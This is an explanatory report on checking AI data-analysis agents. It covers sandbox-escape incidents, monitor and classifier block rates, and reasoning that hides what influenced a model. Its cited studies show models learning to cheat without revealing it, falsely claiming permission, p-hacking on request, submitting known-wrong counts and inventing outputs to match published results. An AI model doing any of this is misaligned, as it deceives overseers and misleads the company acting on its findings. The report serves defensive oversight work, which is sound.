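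Anthropic's classifier for sandbox escapes is stricter, because it also ends the task and alerts a person. The retailer could do the same when its refund agent attempts an outbound connection. The agent never needs one, so that is a good reason to stop the run, and stopping by mistake wastes only a few dollars.

Block rates vary greatly from case to case. Anthropic tested auto mode on the transcripts of its first three incidents and found that it would have blocked 66 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, 55 per cent of Opus 4.7's and 7 per cent of the internal research model's. The research model's run looked unusually like a normal hacking exercise, which auto mode has instructions to allow. In limited tests of what happened after a block, Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack, whereas Mythos 5 often tried something similar and auto mode blocked it again.

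Anthropic's classifiers for cyber misuse flagged more than 40 per cent of the turns in every transcript, including many from before the models reached the internet. They would have stopped both the attacks and the legitimate exercise, so Anthropic does not use them in such tests. OpenAI says its automated review would have flagged many of the dangerous actions in the Hugging Face incident, but does not give a rate.

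People can also dismiss a correct alarm, as OpenAI's on-call staff did in June. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes treated correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so those environments stayed in use. A reviewer who has already seen 79 false alarms in a day has good reason to expect the next to be false too. The retailer could measure this problem by occasionally inserting a harmful action from an old log and checking whether the reviewer catches it.

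### Whether written reasoning is a faithful record

The reasoning in a log may omit what influenced the model, even though it seems to be the most revealing part because it gives a motive for each action. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to a particular answer. If a model changed its answer to match the hint, the hint had probably influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent.

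Those models are old, but the retailer could face a similar problem. If a planted comment led the refund agent to blame the new supplier, the agent might explain its conclusion without mentioning the comment. The log would still show that the comment had been in the agent's prompt.

Written reasoning can still help catch misconduct. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) used one OpenAI model to screen the work of another that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. The screening model caught 95 per cent of the cheating when it could read the reasoning, and 60 per cent when it saw only the actions. But when the researchers penalised the programming model for reasoning that revealed cheating, it learned to cheat without writing about it.

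Developers therefore try not to reward or penalise the reasoning during training. They can still do so by accident, as Anthropic did in a fraction of its training runs before it overhauled its training software in April 2026. In September OpenAI acknowledged that its models' reasoning had become harder to monitor.

In Anthropic's September analysis, including Mythos 5's reasoning in the transcript made screening much worse. Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation, and the screening model accepted this and flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and ran the screening again, the screening model flagged about 50 per cent. Including the reasoning had the opposite effect for the internal research model. The screening model detected the harm only because the agent had written about it, and flagged nothing when given just the actions and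 results.

Anthropic also checked whether Mythos 5's statements reflected what it could tell about its situation. Researchers showed separate copies of the model the results of its actions one at a time, without the rest of the run. The copies judged 79 per cent of these results to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly said so about only 1 per cent of them.

Anthropic reran the model from just before it committed to publishing the package. Clearer signs that the target was real raised the share of reruns in which the model's reasoning acknowledged that it might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45 per cent. The model's stated belief therefore seems to have had little effect on what it did. Anthropic found no sign that the model knew its reasoning was misleading, and warns that models may behave differently in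 unedited runs.

Questioning the agent afterwards is not much more reliable. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13 per cent of answers, but in 27 per cent when researchers told it that nobody outside would see them. Opus 4.7 answered yes 75 per cent of the time when they asked whether it had permission to attack the real company. When they then asked who had given it permission, it acknowledged every time that it had none.

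Logged actions are firmer evidence than the agent's stated reasons because other people and programs can check them. If the log contains the query from step 8, the database's own list of queries should contain it too, and running it again on the same snapshot should give 38,100. A reader can compare the two return rates to check whether the agent gave a good reason for dropping the supplier hypothesis, but nobody can check in the same way whether the agent dropped it for that reason.

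A list of actions may not show why they were harmful or what the agent was trying to do. The log of the police tip shows that Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the form. Anthropic thinks the model was making up example content and not trying to deceive anyone, but that is an interpretation of the transcript, which the company says it may revise.

The retailer can automatically screen every run twice, once with the reasoning and once without it, and investigate an alarm from either screen. On Anthropic's figures, this would have caught all three incidents Anthropic tested. It would also cost more and could produce up to twice as many false alarms, or about 160 a day at the rate reported for auto mode.

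## Experiments on whether unscripted findings are true

A screen for harmful actions would allow the double-counting query, because a wrong number damages nothing inside the sandbox. The harm comes later, if the retailer acts on the number, so a company has to check whether the findings are true.

### Errors that produce no error message

A database rejects a misspelt column name, but it will run a query that answers the wrong question. Besides faulty joins like the one in step 8, Xu and colleagues list faulty filters and unhandled missing values. Many of OpenAI's tables also look alike, so picking the wrong one is easy.

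Suppose the retailer wants the average refund per order, and there are only four orders:

| Order | Refund requested | Refund paid | Parcels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 dollars | 60 dollars | 3 |
| B | 40 dollars | blank | 1 |
| C | blank | blank | 1 |
| D | 20 dollars | 20 dollars | 1 |

The retailer paid 80 dollars on four orders, so the right answer is 20 dollars. An agent could easily get something else:

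- 40 dollars, if it uses SQL's averaging function on the payments. The function skips blanks, so it divides by two orders instead of four.
- 33.33 dollars, if it replaces the blanks with zeros but first joins the orders to a list of parcels. Order A then appears three times, and the query divides 200 dollars by six rows.
- 30 dollars, if it uses the requests instead of the payments and counts the blank as zero. The retailer had rejected the request for order B.

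All three queries run normally and return a plausible amount. Anyone can spot the mistake with four orders, but not with a million.

People make these mistakes too. Tomitsuka and colleagues cite an audit of Spider 2.0-Snow, a widely used test of database queries, which found errors in 62.8 per cent of the published reference answers. Most often, the people who wrote the answers had misread the data or the table structure. A company that tests its agent against hand-written queries, as OpenAI does, should therefore also check the reference answers.

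### Results on a simulated company

Argo-Bench avoids much of this problem because its data come from a simulation, so the graders know facts such as which couriers stole orders. Tomitsuka and colleagues gave 14 models 210 tasks, including forecasting costs, finding fraud and rebuilding financial dashboards. They counted a task as solved if the model scored at least 95 out of 100. These were the four best models and the weakest:

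| Model | Tasks solved | Average score | Model cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34.8% | 59.5 | $4.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28.6% | 51.8 | $3.74 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27.6% | 51.8 | $2.71 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 24.8% | 49.5 | $0.49 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.4% | 5.5 | $0.20 |

Many of the failed runs used sound methods on the wrong data. In one task, the agent had to compare how members and non-members responded to discounts. A member whose card was declined lost the benefits after seven days, but the records showed the contract as active for weeks. Twenty-four of the failed runs relied on the contract dates, and seven of those had all their other figures right to within a few dollars. GPT-6.1 Sol also began with the contract dates, but it found 1,057 orders that contradicted them and started again. It was one of three models to get the table right.

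In another task, the company wanted to cut $9.6 million from couriers' bonuses. GPT-6 Astra carefully estimated where the bonuses bought the fewest hours of work and cut them there. But the company paid bonuses to avoid paying higher rates at busy times, so the plan lost $86,281. Cutting all bonuses evenly would have saved about $400,000, and Claude Opus 5.5 found a plan that saved $3.09 million. When the prompt explained what the bonuses were for and mentioned that some had been randomly withheld, the average score across all models and settings rose from 18.5 to 61.7. A manager can therefore prevent some wrong conclusions by stating the purpose of a question.

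Agents can also notice a problem and submit the answer anyway. In one task, agents had to count the location reports that the couriers' app had sent. The database kept only hourly reports from idle couriers, although the app sent them every half hour. Every monthly count was wrong in 46 of the 47 completed runs. GPT-6 Astra wrote that its count did not establish how many reports the app had sent, but still submitted it.

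The models were overconfident in their forecasts. The ranges they gave should have contained the true value 80 per cent of the time, but did so only 44.8 per cent of the time.

Tomitsuka and colleagues point out that these scores do not measure the error rate at a real company. They ran each task once per model setting, and all the tasks came from one simulated business. Its tables never contradict one another, which makes the work easier than in most companies. But a real company can give its agent notes and definitions that the benchmark leaves out. Results from CODA-BENCH, which uses real public data, also suggest that analysis remains difficult. Zhang and colleagues required agents to find the right files before analysing them, and the best system answered 61.1 per cent of the questions correctly.

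### Whether an answer comes from the data

An agent can get the right answer without learning it from the data. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, tested this with 18 multiple-choice questions about the activity of genes in individual cells. They made altered copies of each dataset, removing the evidence for the correct answer in one and reversing it in another, for example by moving a gene's activity to a different type of cell. These are the results for agents that used Claude models:

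| What the agent received | What it did |
|---|---|
| The original data | Answered correctly in 95% of runs |
| No data, only the question and background | Answered correctly in 83% of runs |
| Data with the evidence removed | Stated in 35% of runs that the data could not settle the question, but usually gave the original answer anyway |
| Data with the evidence reversed | Followed the new evidence in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30% |

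The agents answered correctly, reacted to the removal and followed the reversal in only 41 per cent of cases. In one run, the agent noticed that the gene it needed was missing from the dataset, then named that gene because it was "the only option left".

Prior knowledge seems to explain much of this. When Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with meaningless codes in ten tasks, the share of runs that followed the reversed evidence rose from 58 to 93 per cent. Accuracy on the original data barely changed, so the agents could already analyse the data.

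Most of the runs that kept the original answer after a reversal never mentioned a conflict between the data and established knowledge, which a biologist might reasonably give as a reason to distrust the data. The multiple-choice format also pushed the agents to pick an answer. When Claude Code agents could instead say that the data were insufficient, the credit they received for the original answer after the evidence was removed fell by more than half, and their accuracy on intact data did not fall.

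A model has much less to recall about one retailer's refunds than about well-studied genes, but it might still be biased towards linking a new supplier with faulty goods. The retailer could test for this by swapping the labels of the two size charts in a copy of the data and running the analysis again. If the agent's finding comes from the data, the second analysis should attribute the refunds to the old chart.

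### Trying many hypotheses

Even a correct query can produce a false finding by chance. Analysts commonly call a result significant if its p-value is 0.05 or less. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no real effect, so when there is no effect, a single test has a 5 per cent chance of a false positive.

Suppose the agent compares this month's returns with last month's for 60 shoe models, and nothing has really changed for any of them. At a significance level of 0.05, it should expect 60 × 0.05 = 3 false positives. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95 per cent. A report that mentioned only the most striking model would look convincing, even though the change it described was due to chance.

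The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/60, or about 0.00083. This keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5 per cent, even if the tests are not independent. However, it also makes the agent miss more real effects. An effect with an 80 per cent chance of passing the 0.05 threshold would have only about a 30 per cent chance of passing the stricter one.

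The size-chart finding would survive any such correction, because the gap between return rates of 3.8 and 14.3 per cent is very large for a month's shoe orders. A bigger worry is that something else may also have changed on 7 October. Chance matters more when an agent divides the data into small groups or has been asked to find something interesting.

### Agents asked for a compelling finding

Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, tested what agents with this kind of freedom do when there is nothing to find. They simulated trials of an employment programme with 2,000 participants and no effect on any outcome. The agents could choose which participants to include and which of nine outcomes to analyse, each measured at two dates. The researchers asked them for a "compelling, defensible finding" and told them to explain their choice.

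GPT-6 Luna reported a significant result in 97 of 99 datasets. The rate was 88 per cent for GPT-6.1 Sol and 54 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. Picking the best of 18 independent tests would produce a significant result about 60 per cent of the time, so choosing among the listed outcomes could account for Claude's rate. Picking the best of about 76 tests would produce Luna's rate.

The analyses themselves were sound. When Gunsilius and colleagues ran Luna's programs on new datasets with no effects, the programs gave significant results only 4.1 to 5.9 per cent of the time. The false findings came from choosing an analysis after seeing its result, which is called p-hacking when the aim is a significant result.

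An earlier experiment suggested that assigning opinions to an agent could have a similar effect. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) had agents each fit 100 statistical models and report one. Each analysis took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68. Agents told to hold opposing views on immigration tended to reach opposing conclusions from the same data. The effect disappeared when Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the experiment with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. But Luna was also the model that found something significant in almost every empty dataset, so a model's resistance to one kind of pressure is poor evidence that it will resist another.

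The same problem has appeared in ordinary business use. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that helps Meta's staff analyse product experiments. In some sessions, the agent recommended techniques such as removing the days with unfavourable readings. One user asked whether the result was significant in any seven-day period. Daley and colleagues do not report how often this happened, but Meta now audits completed sessions for it.

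At Meta, ordinary code calculates every figure in the agent's reports, and the model only chooses which procedures to run. This protects well against invented numbers, but the model can still choose a week that makes the results look good.

AI agents may invent numbers when pressed to match published results. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) asked two agents to select whichever defensible approach came closest to a paper's published results. Both made up outputs for analyses they had correctly judged impossible under a neutral prompt, using numbers from the paper they were reproducing. Overall accuracy did not fall, so a company that tracked only accuracy would not have noticed the fabrication.

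### Counting the tests from the log

A Bonferroni correction requires knowing how many tests were run. A human analyst's report often leaves out tests that produced no useful result, but the log of an agent's run includes them. Gunsilius and colleagues gave GPT-6 Luna survey data on immigration and support for welfare. Luna reported that support for helping the unemployed was lower in countries with more immigrants, with a p-value of 0.0123. According to the log, it had tried six measures of support and picked this one because "it has the clearest negative estimate". A Bonferroni correction for six tests raises the p-value to about 0.074, which is no longer significant.

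An agent's comparisons are hard to count from its log. One query that splits refunds into 20 categories is a single log entry but allows 20 comparisons, while a query that the agent repeats after an error adds none. An agent may also drop an idea after glancing at some rows, without running a test. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) reports that when researchers sorted AI analysts' choices into a fixed list of types, about a third of 1,120 items did not fit.

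Agents sometimes correct for multiple tests themselves, but Gunsilius and colleagues found that this did not solve the problem, because the agents decided which tests to count after looking at the data. They propose measuring the selection directly:

1. Run the agent's chosen analysis on many random subsets of the data.
2. Separate the subsets where the p-value is at least as small as the original from those where it is larger.
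3. Rerun the agent from the beginning on subsets of both kinds, and record how often it chooses the same analysis.
4. If it chooses that analysis more often when the result looks good, raise the original p-value accordingly.

For the immigration finding, this gave a corrected p-value of 0.030. Bonferroni was stricter, partly because it does not account for overlap between tests. On the simulated trials with no effects, the method reduced the rate of false findings from 98 to 5.1 per cent. But it took 640 reruns per finding, which would cost the retailer $1,920 if each rerun cost $3, as its refund analysis did. The method also assumes the agent accurately describes the analysis it carried out.

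### Data held back for confirmation

A cheaper safeguard is to keep some data away from the agent. The retailer could randomly split its customers in half and let the agent read the data for only one half. When the agent settles on a finding, the harness tests it once on the other half. If the finding is false, it has a 5 per cent chance of passing, whether the agent tried one hypothesis or 60. Database permissions can stop an agent from looking at the reserved data, whereas a human analyst has to promise not to look.

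The protection weakens if the agent learns the result, changes its analysis and tries again, because the reserved half then becomes part of the search. In 2015 Dwork and colleagues published the reusable holdout, a method for reusing the reserved half that borrows from differential privacy. The agent sends each figure it calculates to software that holds the reserved data. If the figure is close to the same figure calculated from the reserved half, the software returns the agent's own figure, so the agent learns very little about the reserved data. If the two differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, the software returns the reserved figure with noise added and deducts one from a fixed allowance of such answers. The agent can check a great many ideas this way, as long as few of them turn out to be flukes.

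Holding back data protects against chance findings but not against silent errors. For example, a join that counts refunds twice will do so in both halves of the data. The agents that misread membership in Argo-Bench would probably have made the same mistake with another month's data.

### How well reviewers catch mistakes

Reviewers can miss selective reporting even when they know the methods well. Miao and colleagues assigned three reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics to each of 40 analyses by agents. In 31 of the 40, at least two reviewers found no major error, although the analyses included opposing answers to the same questions. The reviewers agreed only weakly with one another. They saw a summary of each method, much as in a published article, so they could not tell that the agent had picked one of 100 results.

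That experiment did not measure how many known errors people catch, or whether they catch more when they can see the code. Better measurements exist for AI reviewers. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30, but all the systems together caught 93. The seven errors they all missed were omissions. An agent's failure to mention 59 other tests is also an omission, so a reviewer needs the log as well as the report.

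Subtle errors are harder to find. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) found that the best systems caught 57 to 73 per cent of the subtlest planted errors, while the weakest missed nearly everything. False alarms seem manageable in one study, *To Err Is Human* (2025), where human researchers confirmed 263 of the 316 mistakes that an AI checker reported in published AI papers. However, the checker found only 60 per cent of the mistakes planted to test it.

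Some indirect evidence suggests that reviewers should have the code. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) describes errors that AI reviewers found and human reviewers had not raised, including data loaded in reverse order and a report whose typed-in results did not match the program's output. A reviewer who saw only a summary would have difficulty finding such errors. The retailer could test whether code helps its own staff by planting known errors in old reports and giving the code to only half of the reviewers.

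An AI reviewer should not know which answer the company expects. In Zhang and Li's experiment, AI judges that had the original answer usually gave a higher score to a run that ignored reversed evidence than to one that followed it. Telling the judges to grade how a run used the evidence, rather than whether it agreed with the answer, largely corrected this.

### What promotion should require

Before anyone acts on a finding, the company should rerun the analysis on data the agent has never seen. The agent must first state exactly what it predicts, and the harness then runs the approved version of its code, which the agent cannot revise. The simulated trials suggest this misses fewer real effects than correcting the p-value afterwards. When Gunsilius and colleagues added a real effect to the trials, the agents' chosen analyses detected it in new data 67.9 per cent of the time, compared with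 49.5 per cent for the researchers' p-value correction.

The retailer can run an experiment to get new data on the size chart. If the web team shows the old chart to a random half of customers and the new chart to the rest, anything else that changed on 7 October will affect both groups equally. With return rates like those in the report, about 270 orders in each group would give a 99 per cent chance of detecting a significant difference, though the retailer would have to wait for customers to send the shoes back.

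Someone also needs to check the finding independently, starting from the question and the original tables rather than the agent's report. A second agent is useful because analysts often disagree. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) notes that 73 human teams tested one hypothesis on the same data and disagreed even on the direction of the effect. *ForkSCOPE* cites a study in which AI analysts' conclusions varied about as widely as people's. If two agents disagree, the company knows that the answer depends on choices it has not examined.

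Agreement between runs is weaker evidence, since 46 of the 47 runs that counted location reports in Argo-Bench missed the correct figures. A different source of data is a better check than another copy of the same model. At the retailer, a colleague could compare the refunds table with the warehouse's count of returned shoes, which would reveal a double count whatever the agent had assumed.

A named person should make the decision after seeing the result on new data, the number of comparisons in the log and any objection the checker could not resolve. At Meta, the people running an experiment decide whether to launch, but Daley and colleagues acknowledge that experimenters want positive results. To guard against this, launches are supposed to depend on measures, success criteria and a duration fixed before the experiment starts. The retailer could do the same and also choose a decision-maker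 who gains nothing from a particular answer.

How much to check a finding depends on what the company would do with it. The web team can switch a size chart back within minutes, so modest evidence is enough to try a new one. Cancelling the shoe supplier's contract would be much harder to undo, so the retailer should not do that based on one agent's report alone.
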